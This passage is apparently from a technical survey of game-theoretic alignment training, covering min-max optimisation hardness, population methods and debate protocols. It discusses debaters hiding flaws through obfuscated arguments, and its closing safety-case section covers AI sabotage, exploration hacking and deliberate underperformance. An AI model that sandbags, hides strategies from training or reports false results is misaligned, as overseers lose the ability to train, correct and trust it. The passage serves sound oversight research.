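Sequential local points don't always exist either, and the best global solution may not be one. Jin and colleagues give the example 0.2xy − cos y, with x between −1 and 1 and y between −2π and 2π. X does best by committing to x = 0, and Y can then reply equally well with π or −π. Any other x lets Y get a higher payoff by choosing a y with the same sign as x. But when y = π, the payoff increases with x, so gradient descent moves x below zero. Zero is the right choice only because Y would then jump to −π, and the slope at the current y doesn't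 account for that jump.

The guarantee at a local min-max point is weak evidence of safety because it covers only attackers whose weights are close to those of the attacker the defender trained against. A safety claim has to cover every attacker, including one trained from a different starting point or a person with a new idea, and either may be far outside that region.

Mangoubi and Vishnoi (2020), in *Greedy Adversarial Equilibrium*, show how small the region can be. Suppose a point counts as an equilibrium if neither player can gain more than ε by moving its weights a distance of at most δ. For smooth payoffs between −1 and 1, such points may not exist once δ exceeds roughly √ε. Below that threshold, and with no limits on the weights, any local minimum or maximum of the payoff counts, so a point can qualify even though the payoff is at a minimum in both players' weights. If ε is 0.01,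 the threshold is around 0.1, ignoring constants. A move of that length, spread evenly over a billion weights, changes each one by about three millionths.

Mangoubi and Vishnoi propose an alternative that limits opponents by computing ability instead of distance. Their equilibrium covers every opponent that the current one could reach by a greedy search, meaning a path along which its payoff keeps rising or curves upwards. An approximate version always exists if payoffs are bounded and smooth enough, and their algorithm finds one in a number of evaluations polynomial in the number of weights. This covers many more opponents than a small ball does, but it leaves out any attacker that would have to get worse before getting better. That might include an attacker that gains nothing until it has mastered a cipher.

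### How hard the search can be

Even local min-max points can be hard to find. The hardness results mostly concern *stationary points*, where no allowed move improves either player's objective by more than ε to first order. Every local min-max point approximately meets this condition, so if stationary points are hard to find, local min-max points are too.

The results rely on a class of problems called PPAD, which is defined by a search problem that can be pictured as a network of one-way streets. Each junction has at most one street leading in and one leading out. A short program gives the neighbours of any junction, and one junction is known to be the start of a route. That route must end somewhere, so a second endpoint exists, but in a network with 2ᴺ junctions the route can be too long for any computer to follow. PPAD consists of the problems that reduce to finding another endpoint. A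 problem is *PPAD-hard* if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in PPAD, and *PPAD-complete* if it also belongs to the class. Computing a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game that is not zero-sum is PPAD-complete. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any PPAD-complete problem.

The class CLS adds a number to each node of PPAD's graph, and this number rises along every path. The paths are no shorter, but the search now has a measure of progress. Finding a point where gradient descent stops is CLS-complete, with the loss as the measure of progress. *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Bernasconi and Castiglioni, 2026) points out that gradient descent-ascent has no such measure in general and connects this to its tendency to cycle. CLS lies inside PPAD, so CLS-hardness is a weaker result than PPAD-hardness.

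*The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis, 2020) proved that finding an approximate local min-max point is PPAD-complete when the players' moves are kept small enough that such a point must exist. If the players may make large moves, even deciding whether a solution exists is NP-hard. The PPAD-hardness proof needs *coupled constraints*, where one player's choice limits the other's options, so it doesn't cover most alignment games. Those games usually have *product constraints*, because the attacker's weights don't restrict which weights the defender may use.

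*Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2024) explains that coupling makes a large difference. The table shows current results on finding approximate local solutions, where "coupled" means that a single convex constraint applies to the two players' choices together.

| Payoff | Product constraints | Coupled constraints |
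|---|---|---|
| Convex for the minimiser, concave for the maximiser | Efficient, even at high precision | Efficient |
| Nonconvex for the minimiser, concave for the maximiser | Efficient at moderate precision | PPAD-complete |
| Nonconvex and nonconcave | PPAD-complete | PPAD-complete |

The bottom entry for product constraints was open until 2026, when Bernasconi and Castiglioni proved PPAD-hardness for players who each choose a list of numbers between 0 and 1. Their construction combines two hard problems so that any stationary point solves at least one of them. The more obvious way to build a hard game is to make one player imitate the other, but in a zero-sum game this gives the imitated player a reason to move away.

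Two further papers rule out possible ways around the hardness result. *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2026) considers algorithms that learn about the payoff only by querying its value and slope at chosen points, as gradient training does. In the worst case, the number of queries grows exponentially with the number of variables, even at moderate precision and with unlimited computation between queries. For minimising a single loss, on the order of 1/ε² queries are enough. The exponential bound doesn't depend on any unproven assumption about PPAD. *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2026) shows that the problem is PPAD-hard even when the payoff is a quadratic polynomial with no squared terms in which each variable appears at most three times.

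*CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Kalavasis, Patsilinakos and colleagues, October 2026) studies the game when each player chooses a single number. It shows that even then, finding an approximate resting point of gradient descent-ascent is CLS-hard, and any deterministic algorithm needs on the order of 1/√ε queries to reach accuracy ε. This result concerns high precision. With only two numbers, searching a fine grid finds a moderately accurate solution in reasonable time, but no deterministic algorithm can gain each further decimal place with a fixed number of extra queries.

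All these theorems show that some games are too hard for any efficient algorithm, but not that a debate between two language models is one of them. Researchers built the payoffs in the hard games to encode logic circuits. Ordinary deep learning has similar worst-case results. Minimising the training error of a two-layer network is NP-hard, yet developers train much larger networks every day. The theorems do rule out a general guarantee that gradient training will reach even a local solution, so an argument that it does so in an alignment game must rely on specific properties of that game.

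One such feature is that the payoff is linear in each player's policy, so a zero-sum game with a short list of strategies is easy to solve by linear programming. Language games are harder because the number of possible responses is huge, about 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ in the earlier example, and because training adjusts policies only indirectly, through weights.

### Averages and past opponents

The oldest positive result is that the players' average strategies form an approximate equilibrium if both players have low average regret. A player's *regret* is the extra payoff it would have earned by playing the best single fixed strategy in every round. Suppose Y earns v per round on average, X loses the same amount, and neither player's average regret exceeds ε. No fixed strategy would have earned Y more than v + ε per round against the strategies X used, so X's average strategy loses at most v + ε against any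 opponent. By the same argument, Y's average strategy earns at least v − ε against any opponent. The two average strategies therefore form a 2ε-equilibrium.

The final model has no such guarantee and may still be cycling, so a developer who wanted the guarantee would have to deploy the saved models as a population.

The average regret of a *no-regret* algorithm tends to zero. In *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) ask whether such algorithms can work when the list of N possible actions is too long to read. They assume access to an *optimisation oracle*, which returns the best response to an opponent's past play. An exact oracle is not enough in general, because the regret of an efficient algorithm can still grow with √N. A *smooth* oracle, which adds random noise to the payoffs before picking the best response, reduces the total regret over T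 rounds to about √(T ln N). The noise keeps a player from switching predictably whenever two actions are nearly tied.

The logarithm makes an enormous N manageable in theory. For 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ responses and an average regret of 0.1, the formula gives about 1.15 million rounds, ignoring constants. But every round needs a call to the oracle, and for a language model, approximating a best response well may take a full training run. Chen and colleagues tried simple forms of noise in small debate experiments and found an improvement in some settings.

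*Population methods* also use past opponents, but they run fewer rounds, and each round takes more compute. In *fictitious play*, each new model trains against the average of all earlier ones. *Double oracle* keeps a pool of models, computes an equilibrium among them, trains a best response to that equilibrium and adds it to the pool. In rock-paper-scissors, a pool that starts with rock adds paper. Paper beats rock, so the equilibrium of this pool is pure paper, and the best response to it is scissors. Once the pool contains all three, its equilibrium is that of the full game, an equal mixture. A player who trained only against the latest opponent would cycle through the three forever. Keeping older opponents in the pool also helps a defender keep its ability to handle old attacks.

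The exploitability of both methods tends to zero in theory, but each addition to the pool requires solving a whole reinforcement learning problem, and there can be many additions. In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) tested whether this effort improves results. They wrote code that computes exact exploitability for five games with hidden information or simultaneous moves, including tic-tac-toe with hidden moves and a version of liar's dice. Across more than 7,000 training runs, methods based on fictitious play, double oracle and regret minimisation did not outperform simpler *policy gradient* methods, which directly adjust a policy towards actions that led to higher reward. One of these simpler methods was PPO, which developers have used widely for RLHF.

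The simpler methods needed careful tuning. Good settings reward randomness in the policy more than is usual in single-player problems, and Rudolph and colleagues suggest that earlier researchers may have missed them for this reason. The games have millions of decision points, which is a lot for exact measurement but very few compared with language.

### Pulling both players towards a reference

A reward for randomness is one form of *regularisation*, which adds a penalty for moving away from a reference policy. In the game xy, this penalty stops the cycling. Suppose X is penalised by (λ/2)x² and Y by (λ/2)y². Each step of simultaneous gradient descent-ascent then multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium by (1 − ηλ)² + η². With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.2, this factor is about 0.970, compared with 1.01 without the penalties, and the distance falls below a millionth of its starting value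 within 1,000 steps.

In this example the reference happens to be the equilibrium. Suppose instead that the penalties pull both players of matching pennies towards always showing heads, so that x and y both have a reference of 1. With λ still at 0.2, training settles where Even shows heads about 62% of the time and Odd about 42%. Training no longer cycles, but it has converged to the equilibrium of the game with penalties rather than that of matching pennies, and Even's exploitability is 0.23.

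Moving the reference removes the error. If both players take their new strategies as the reference and train again, each repetition cuts the distance from the true equilibrium to about a fifth of its previous value. *Regularised Nash dynamics* works this way, and *NashDreamer* (2026) contrasts it with *magnetic mirror descent*, which keeps the reference fixed. Regularised Nash dynamics provably converges to a Nash equilibrium, while magnetic mirror descent is only guaranteed to reach a smoothed equilibrium that remains exploitable. Gradually weakening the penalty also removes the error, according to *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (2026). These proofs apply to strategies written out in full, so they don't cover the strong results with neural networks in Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces.

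*NashPG* (Yu, Liu and L., 2025) proves that each round of regularisation moves its version closer to an equilibrium, according to a standard measure of distance between policies. The practical algorithm matched or beat earlier methods on benchmark games. It also ran on no-limit Texas hold'em, where the results come from matches against other programs, not measured exploitability.

In a two-player version of RLHF, the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model can stabilize training, but it also makes the equilibrium depend partly on that model. To avoid this, several algorithms for learning from human preferences measure drift from a reference model that they update during training.

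### Convexity hidden behind the weights

The guarantees for regularised games assume that training adjusts policies directly. *Solving Neural Min-Max Games* (Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2025) instead analyses training on the networks' weights. It studies *hidden* convex-concave games, where the payoff is convex-concave in the networks' outputs but not in their weights. For two-layer networks, it proves that alternating gradient descent-ascent converges to a Nash equilibrium with high probability, and that the error shrinks exponentially.

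Hidden convexity alone doesn't guarantee that gradient training reaches an equilibrium. In the earlier version of matching pennies, Even's network has one weight w and shows heads with probability (1 + sin w)/2, whose slope is zero at w = π/2. If both networks start there, both always show heads and neither gets a gradient, even though Odd loses every round. The corresponding problem in larger networks is *rank collapse*, where small changes to the weights can no longer move the outputs in some direction. Training can then stall at a point that is not an equilibrium.

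Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis show that a sufficiently wide network with random Gaussian starting weights can, with high probability, move its outputs in every direction. They then bound the total distance the weights travel during training and show that it is too short to reach a region where the network would lose this ability.

The theorem requires very wide networks. The number of hidden units must grow roughly as n³/d, where n is the number of training examples and d is the size of each input. Ignoring constants and logarithms, this gives 10 million units for 1,000 examples of size 100, and 10¹⁵ for a million examples of size 1,000. The proof also assumes that an equilibrium exists and requires a strongly convex penalty on each network's outputs, so the result also depends on regularisation. The theorem does not cover language models, which have many layers of moderate width. It does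 show that gradient training can solve some neural games despite the hardness results.

### Training one player faster than the other

Training can also use different step sizes for the two players. If Y takes much larger steps than X, Y stays close to its best nearby reply, and X in effect descends the payoff that results from that reply. Jin and colleagues prove that, as the ratio of Y's step size to X's grows without limit, the stable resting points of gradient descent-ascent become exactly the sequential local min-max points, apart from degenerate cases. With equal step sizes, training can also be stable at points that are neither simultaneous nor sequential local solutions.

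The game xy is one of the degenerate cases. Its payoff is linear in y, so Y has no maximum to settle on. In the limit of small steps, players learning at different speeds trace ellipses instead of circles. Alignment payoffs are also linear in each player's policy, so a difference in speed may need a regularising penalty to work.

A stronger version gives X an oracle that finds a nearly best response for the opponent among all strategies, not just nearby ones. X then runs gradient descent on its true worst-case payoff, and Jin and colleagues show that it approaches a point where that payoff is almost flat. In matching pennies, Odd's worst-case loss is |x|, so Odd moves steadily towards playing heads and tails with equal probability, then stays within one step of that strategy. Even keeps switching between always playing heads and always playing tails, so the pair is never at equilibrium. But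 Odd's strategy is almost unexploitable, which is enough for a developer who releases only the defender.

The small steps are essential. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2022) studies what happens when both players respond fully to each other's latest move. A linear classifier sorts data into two classes, +1 and −1, by weighting each feature. An adversary may shift every feature by up to a fixed amount. The classifier retrains completely on the shifted data, the adversary computes the worst shift against the new classifier, and the cycle repeats.

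If a feature averages 0.1 in class +1 and −0.1 in class −1, the classifier gives it a positive weight. An adversary with a budget of 0.3 then shifts class +1 down and class −1 up by that amount, so the averages become −0.2 and 0.2. Retrained on these data, the classifier gives the feature a negative weight. The adversary reverses its shift, the averages become 0.4 and −0.4, and the weight turns positive again. Balcan and colleagues prove that if the data contain enough of these fragile features and the penalty on large weights is strong enough, the classifier never converges and always keeps a substantial share of its weight on features that the adversary can reverse.

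Yet the game has a Nash equilibrium in pure strategies, and every equilibrium selects the same classifier, which gives fragile features zero weight. The adversary can sustain this equilibrium by shifting each fragile feature just enough to make its average the same in both classes, so that the feature no longer helps the classifier. But once the weight is zero, the adversary gains nothing from choosing this shift over any other, and if the weight is nonzero, it prefers to use its whole budget. Alternating best responses therefore fail to reach the equilibrium, as in matching pennies.

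Balcan and colleagues also analyse a procedure that does reach the robust classifier. For a linear model, a simple formula gives the worst shift for any set of weights. Substituting it into the loss turns the game into an ordinary minimisation problem. A defender that takes one small step against each fresh worst-case attack descends the same loss. For a language model, no formula gives the worst prompt, so developers have to train an attacker to look for it. That attacker is an imperfect oracle, and in Jin and colleagues' theorem, the oracle's error limits how close the defender is guaranteed to get, however long training continues.

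## What the debate theorems prove

No general theorem guarantees that training will solve a game between networks, so a lot depends on the rules of the particular game. Of the four alignment games, debate has the most developed theory. Its theorems give rules for a judge and two debaters, usually named Alice and Bob, under which correct answers provably earn more reward than incorrect ones. The theorems differ in which questions they cover, how much computation the debaters need, and how the opponent must play for a debater to benefit from honesty.

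### One path through the argument

Irving and colleagues illustrate their game with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. All the possible arguments and replies form a tree, and the debate follows a single path through it, so the judge never hears about Bali's beaches or Alaska's weather. If both debaters choose their best move at every branch, that path is evidence about the whole tree, much as an amateur can watch one game between two Go professionals and see who is probably stronger. The rules allow both debaters to give the same answer, so neither is forced to defend a lie.

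A debate about counting primes shows how much a weak judge can learn this way. Suppose Alice claims there are seven primes below 16, when there are actually six. The rules make her split the range in half and give a count for each part, and she says four below 8 and three from 8 to 15. At least one of these counts must be false, and Bob challenges the three. Alice then claims one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15, and Bob challenges the two. Two more rounds leave her claiming that 15 is prime, which the judge can refute by dividing by 3. Each round halves the range, so a debate about all numbers of up to 1,000 binary digits takes only 1,000 rounds. The judge only has to add up counts and test one number.

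Irving and colleagues generalise this with complexity classes, which group problems by the resources needed to solve them. Working alone, a judge limited to polynomial time (time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length) can solve the problems in P. A judge who checks a solution proposed by one agent can solve those in NP. A debate with polynomially many turns can solve those in PSPACE, the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. For every problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge under which optimal play gives the correct answer.

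The judge doesn't need to read much of the debate either. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, count the bits a judge has to inspect. Suppose the question is what a logic circuit with about a million gates will output. Alice writes down the value at every gate, and Bob names one gate whose value doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads Bob's 20-bit message and three of Alice's one-bit values, or 23 bits in total. For every problem that this kind of debate can settle efficiently, the number of bits grows only logarithmically with the question's length.

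The general results assume debaters with unlimited computing power. In the prime-counting debate, Bob has to know which of Alice's counts is false, and the best method that Irving and colleagues cite for counting the primes below 2ⁿ takes roughly 2^(n/2) steps, which is far too many to carry out for n = 1,000. The results also assume optimal play. Irving and colleagues hoped that near-optimal debaters would still try to be honest, but conceded that they had no solid argument for this.

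### Questions on which the truth loses

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, formalize the hope for honest equilibria by calling a debate *ε-truth promoting* if the winning answer is within ε of the truth in every possible state of the world and at every Nash equilibrium. Here ε measures the error in the answer, not the gain from changing strategy. A debate whose judge tosses a coin fails the definition because the definition covers all equilibria.

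Kovařík and Carey apply the definition to a simple model, *feature debate*. The world is a long list of facts, and the correct answer is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on some of them. In each of N rounds, each debater reveals one fact, which it can't misreport. The judge updates an estimate of the answer by Bayes' rule, ignoring that the debaters choose what to reveal, and rewards the debater whose answer is closer to the final estimate.

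If the answer depends on at most N facts, the debate is truth promoting, because either debater alone can reveal all of them. With N + 1 relevant facts, the worst-case error can reach 1, the maximum, and the average error can reach one half.

Some questions are hard because one side needs more evidence than the other. Suppose the answer is 1 if ten facts all hold and 0 otherwise. Each fact has a prior probability of one half, and all ten hold. In five rounds, an honest debater can establish five of them while the opponent talks about something irrelevant. The judge then puts the chance that all ten hold at 1/32, so the best answer to give is 1/32, although the true answer is 1. If the answer depends instead on whether an odd or even number of the ten facts hold, a judge who has learned nine of them still considers odd and even equally likely, so an opponent only has to avoid helping. Debaters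 can also stall by revealing facts that look damaging until someone explains them. The honest debater needs at least one statement to explain each fact, and the judge may lose patience before all of them are explained.

Debate works better when the facts are independent pieces of evidence, such as answers from unrelated survey respondents. Each fact then shifts the judge's log-odds by a fixed amount, whatever else the judge has heard. Both debaters present their strongest evidence, and the game has a single equilibrium answer. In log-odds, that answer's error is the difference between the evidence each side had no time to present. Kovařík and Carey also suggest testing a debate by reversing the order of the speakers. If the payoffs change a lot, the debate is probably far from truth promoting.

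The prime-counting debate stayed short because Alice had to commit to counts over whole ranges, and Bob could steer the debate towards a false count. Feature debate has no such high-level claims, because its debaters can only cite single facts. Kovařík and Carey consider these claims critical to debate's success.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

High-level claims help only if Bob can tell which of them is false. Suppose Alice says a 600-digit number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. She divides the possible factors into ranges and claims of each range that it contains no factor. Both debaters can quickly check with a standard test that the number isn't prime, so they know at least one of her claims is false. But to find a false one, Bob would have to factor the number, and widely used encryption relies on this being infeasible. This is an *obfuscated argument*,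 meaning that both debaters know it contains a flaw but neither can find it efficiently.

Such arguments are easy to construct. To defend a false claim C, Alice can choose a statement S that nobody can readily settle, then assert both "if S, then C" and "if not S, then C". Together these imply C. Exactly one of them is false, and which one depends on S. If she splits every claim this way, ten rounds in a row, she has 1,024 claims, only one of them false, and checking one at random will almost certainly miss it.

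The judge can't reject every argument in which Bob suspects a flaw he can't find, because Bob could say the same about a long argument that is correct. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* notes that obfuscation also emerged in earlier experiments, in which people debated physics problems. When an argument is obfuscated, refuting a lie is harder than telling it, which contradicts the central claim behind debate. Researchers have since proposed three protocols to deal with the problem.

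### Writing out every step

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) requires Alice to write out her whole argument in steps that a person could check. Bob either accepts it or names one step as a mistake, and the judge checks only that step. Alice gains nothing from an obfuscated argument, because Bob can go through the steps one at a time. "Doubly-efficient" means that the honest debaters run in polynomial time and the judge needs far less time than they do.

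If the argument has T steps, each honest debater's work grows in proportion to T log T, while the number of human judgments the judge needs does not depend on T. The debater with the correct answer can win against any opponent, even one with unlimited computing power, so honesty is a dominant strategy. This version relies on *cross-examination*, which lets the judge read selected parts of the transcript and participants question separate copies of a debater. Without it, Alice can state what the computation's memory contains at the halfway point, and Bob can choose which half to dispute, as in the prime-counting debate. The judge's work then grows with the amount of memory the computation uses.

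People don't always agree, so Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras also analyse judgments that vary at random. One of their examples is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice leaves out a study and predicts that three quarters of people would call its method flawed. If Bob disputes this, the judge asks a sample of people, and Alice wins if the share who call the method flawed is close enough to her prediction. In this setting, the honest debater wins at least 60% of the time, and repeating the debate raises that figure.

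In this version, the number of human judgments grows with K², where K measures how sensitive the final answer is to those judgments. Changing the probability of every judgment by at most δ changes the probability of the final answer by at most Kδ. If K stays fixed, so does the number of judgments, but the constants in the published protocol give about 20 million even when K is 1. A version formalised in the proof checker Lean uses different constants.

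The protocol's main limitation is that Alice has to write everything out. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the human-checkable form of a computation can be too long for an AI to produce, even when there is a short form that another AI could check. For such arguments, the debaters have to expand only one branch at a time, which brings back the problem of obfuscation.

### Estimating where the flaw might be

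In prover-estimator debate, Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, the *prover*, answers the question and splits her claim into subclaims. Bob, the *estimator*, estimates the probability that each is true. Alice picks a subclaim, states whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right, and splits it again. Bob then estimates the probabilities of the new subclaims. If these estimates imply a different probability for the subclaim Alice picked, she receives a reward proportional to the difference if she predicted its direction correctly, and a penalty if she got it wrong. In the final round, a human judgment replaces Bob's new estimates.

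Suppose Alice hides one false subclaim among ten, and neither debater can tell which it is. Bob gives each subclaim a 10% chance of being false. Whichever one Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only 0.1, and if she does the same one level down, it will be off by at most 0.01. Alice can gain only by knowing where Bob is wrong, which she doesn't know in this case.

An honest Alice needs protection too, because a dishonest Bob could spread small doubts over many true subclaims. The protocol therefore guarantees her a reward only if her argument is *ρ-stable*, meaning that if each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most δ, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρδ. The rewards also grow by a factor of ρ each round, so Alice's gain when Bob's estimates are finally checked against human judgment outweighs her earlier losses. This definition of stability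 comes from a July 2026 revision of *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, which corrected an error in the main theorem of an earlier version.

A verdict based on a large majority of studies is stable because a few bad studies won't overturn it, but a long mathematical proof is unstable because one bad step invalidates it. Bob can therefore defeat a correct proof by doubting every step a little. This makes the protocol less useful but not less safe, since a dishonest Alice still can't gain from an unstable argument.

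The theorem concerns approximate Stackelberg equilibria in which Alice is the leader. Let d be the number of levels in the debate and α the most that either player could gain by deviating, with Bob free to respond to Alice's strategy. If α is below ε/ρ^(d+1), Alice answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly. With ρ = 4, three levels and a target of at most 5% errors, α must be below 0.01/256, or about 0.00004, in a game where the payoff from the last round alone can be as high as 1. The theorem therefore applies only if training comes extremely close to the equilibrium. Alice must also have a stable argument, with subclaims she can answer, for all but about 0.004% of questions. Because the theorem guarantees only her average accuracy over the training questions, she could still be wrong every time on a rare type of question.

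Bob's strategy can also require a lot of computation. The bound on the size of his computation contains a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per round. This factor is about 33,000 for q = 5 but about 10⁸⁹ for q = 99, so the theorem is useful only when Alice splits her claims into a few parts at a time. The theorem also proves only that a suitable Bob exists. The proof constructs his estimates by gradient descent, comparing them with the correct answers at each step, so running this procedure requires already knowing those answers. The theorem doesn't guarantee that ordinary training will find an equally good Bob.

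### Checking a random subclaim

The protocol of Li and colleagues gives Bob a simpler task. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and states whether each is true. Her answers must support the claim under an agreed rule, such as a majority vote. If a small number of errors could overturn her conclusion, Bob points this out and she loses immediately. Otherwise, Bob picks one subclaim at random, and Alice has to defend her answer in the same way. After d levels, a human judges the last subclaim.

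In Li and colleagues' example, a claim counts as true if most of 99 published papers are correct and support it. Suppose Alice lists 66 papers that she says do. If the claim is false, at most 49 really do, so at least 17 of her 66 entries are false. Checking one of the 66 at random finds a false entry with probability at least 17/66, slightly more than 1/4. If she lists only 50 papers, a single false entry could change the result, and a random check might find it with probability only 1/50, so the protocol doesn't allow such an argument.

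*Fractional block sensitivity* extends this reasoning to any rule for combining subclaims. Each subclaim gets a weight, chosen so that every set of errors that would overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The sensitivity is the smallest possible sum of all the subclaims' weights. If Bob picks subclaims with probabilities proportional to these weights, his chance of hitting an error in such a set is at least 1 divided by the sensitivity. In the example, each of the 66 papers gets a weight of 1/17, so the sensitivity is about 3.9. If all 99 papers had to support the claim, the sensitivity would be 99. An argument has sensitivity of at most ρ exactly when it is ρ-stable, so this protocol covers the same class of problems as prover-estimator debate.

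Suppose the rules allow a sensitivity of up to 4 and the debate has three levels. If Alice's answer is false, at least one of her subclaims must be false, and the same applies each time Bob picks a false one. He therefore reaches a false subclaim at the bottom with probability at least (1/4)³, or 1/64. Bob may miss the lie in most single runs, but his chance of catching it in 293 runs is at least 1 − (63/64)²⁹³, or about 99%. Each run needs one human judgment, whereas checking the full tree would require judging all 99³ = 970,299 leaves. An honest Alice with a suitable argument never loses a run, provided she knows the answers to all her subclaims.

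Repetition also strengthens the incentive to be honest. If each debate consists of one run, a false answer may lower Alice's chance of winning by only 1/64. Against a Bob who follows the protocol, she could answer 6.4% of questions falsely and reduce her overall win rate by 0.001. If she had to win all 293 runs, she could answer only about 0.1% of questions falsely for the same reduction.

### What each equilibrium asks of training

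| Protocol | Problems covered | Equilibrium concept | Where correctness holds | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original debate | PSPACE | Dominant strategy | Every question | Debaters need unlimited computing power |
| Doubly-efficient debate | Those with an argument that Alice can write out in full | Dominant strategy | Every question | Debaters' work grows with T log T for T steps |
| Prover-estimator debate | Those with a stable argument whose subclaims Alice can answer | Stackelberg, with Alice leading | On average over questions | Bob's computation grows with 2^(3q) for q subclaims per round |
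| Block-sensitivity debate | The same as for prover-estimator debate | Dominant strategy | Every question | Catching lies reliably takes on the order of ρ^d log n runs for questions of length n |

In prover-estimator debate, the strategy Bob needs depends on Alice's, so when training changes Alice, his old estimates may have errors that she can exploit. If he hasn't caught up, a dishonest Alice can earn more reward than an honest one, and the next update will make her more dishonest. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* recommends several updates to Bob for every update to Alice, to keep him close to a best response. How good Bob's training has to be depends on how well Alice can exploit his errors, and developers can't easily measure that.

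When honesty is a dominant strategy, an Alice with a suitable argument never gains by switching to lying, even if Bob is weak or outdated. However, dominance here only requires honesty to do *at least as well* as lying. If Bob always picked the first subclaim, Alice could lie about all the others without penalty, and training wouldn't push her towards either honesty or lying.

Block-sensitivity debate makes this problem easier to solve because Bob doesn't need to know which subclaims are false. In the majority example, he only has to pick a random paper from Alice's list. Ordinary software could do this, so developers would only need to train Alice. This would also avoid a cycle that Irving and colleagues feared, in which both debaters become honest, forget how to expose lies because they no longer encounter any, and one then starts lying again and wins.

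### Human judgment as a fixed oracle

All these protocols treat human judgment as an *oracle*, which answers questions without showing how it reaches its answers. In most versions, the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question, but in doubly-efficient debate with random judgments, each possible answer to a question has a fixed probability.

Under the fixed-answer assumption, Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do much better than theirs. If every step in a tree of subclaims has sensitivity of at least ρ and the questions at the bottom are all different, any reliable method of checking the tree needs on the order of ρ^d judgments, even if Bob is honest and can see the whole tree. For ρ = 4, three levels (d = 3) and 99% reliability, the lower bound is 63 judgments, compared with the protocol's 293. The bound also counts human judgments that Bob predicts himself, so moving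 work from the judge to Bob doesn't avoid it. Doing substantially better would require a less sensitive argument from Alice or further assumptions about human judgment, beyond its ability to answer questions.

The oracle is also the reason for using two debaters. For ordinary computations, a single untrusted AI can prove the answer to any PSPACE problem to a polynomial-time judge, but this requires a precise mathematical description of the computation, and nobody has one for human judgment. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) objects that debate relies on two equally capable models, one of which is truthful, and identifies two cases where one model is enough. In the first, the result must stay the same even if a small fraction of the oracle's answers change. If that fraction is 5%, the judge needs on the order of 20 oracle answers to catch a cheating model that has limited computing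 power. In the second, the oracle must be a low-degree polynomial, and the judge needs only one answer. A database can be encoded as such a polynomial, but only with access to its contents, so this method doesn't carry over to human judgment.

The theorems don't cover all the mistakes that real judges make. Suppose the human judge in block-sensitivity debate gets 1% of the final subclaims wrong at random. An honest Alice would then lose at least one of her 293 runs about 95% of the time, so a single loss would no longer prove that she lied. Developers could instead measure her loss rate, which would be about 1% if she is honest and at least 2.5% if she is not, but telling these rates apart takes more runs.

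Extra runs don't help if the mistakes are systematic. Alice could then design her arguments so that every false branch ends in a question that people reliably get wrong. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras leave open whether debate can work with an oracle that answers some questions incorrectly. The existing proofs treat whatever the oracle answers as the truth.

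## What happens when models are trained to debate

The debate theorems assume debaters that play at or near equilibrium, so a developer relying on them would have to show that training had produced such debaters. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* examines what this would take. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Here, the setting is an AI company where an AI agent does research. The agent works in a sealed data centre for about 12 hours at a time, does work that would take people one or two weeks, and sends back something like a research paper. The main worry is sabotage, such as reporting false results.

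### What the safety case needs from training

Training has to bring the debaters close to the *global* equilibrium, where neither could earn much more by switching to any other policy. Networks of practical size must be able to play this equilibrium, which the protocol theorems are meant to prove. Developers can check whether rewards have stopped rising and answers look reasonable, but these signs only suggest a local equilibrium. The sketch's only evidence that the equilibrium is also global is that fast algorithms exist for Stackelberg games whose strategies fit in a table. Strategies for debates between language models don't fit in a table, and the sketch has no good evidence that training won't get stuck at a poor local solution.

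The debaters must also not hold back. In *exploration hacking*, a model deliberately avoids strategies that would earn high rewards, so that training never reinforces them. For example, a debater might never use a good counterargument that it wants to hide from people. Its rewards would then level off as if it had reached equilibrium. The sketch lists ideas for ruling this out, but none is known to work. One idea is to freeze the first debater and keep training its opponent. If the frozen debater's reward barely falls, it was probably not holding back.

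Experiments have given mixed results on whether debate training removes deliberate underperformance. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) prompted a model to give wrong answers. Debate training overrode the instruction, and the model reached about the same peak accuracy as when trained without the instruction. They call this a relatively mild test, and they did not test debate training on misbehaviour learned in earlier training. Brown, Kirch and colleagues (2026) found that weaker judges and longer debates slow the removal of deliberate underperformance.

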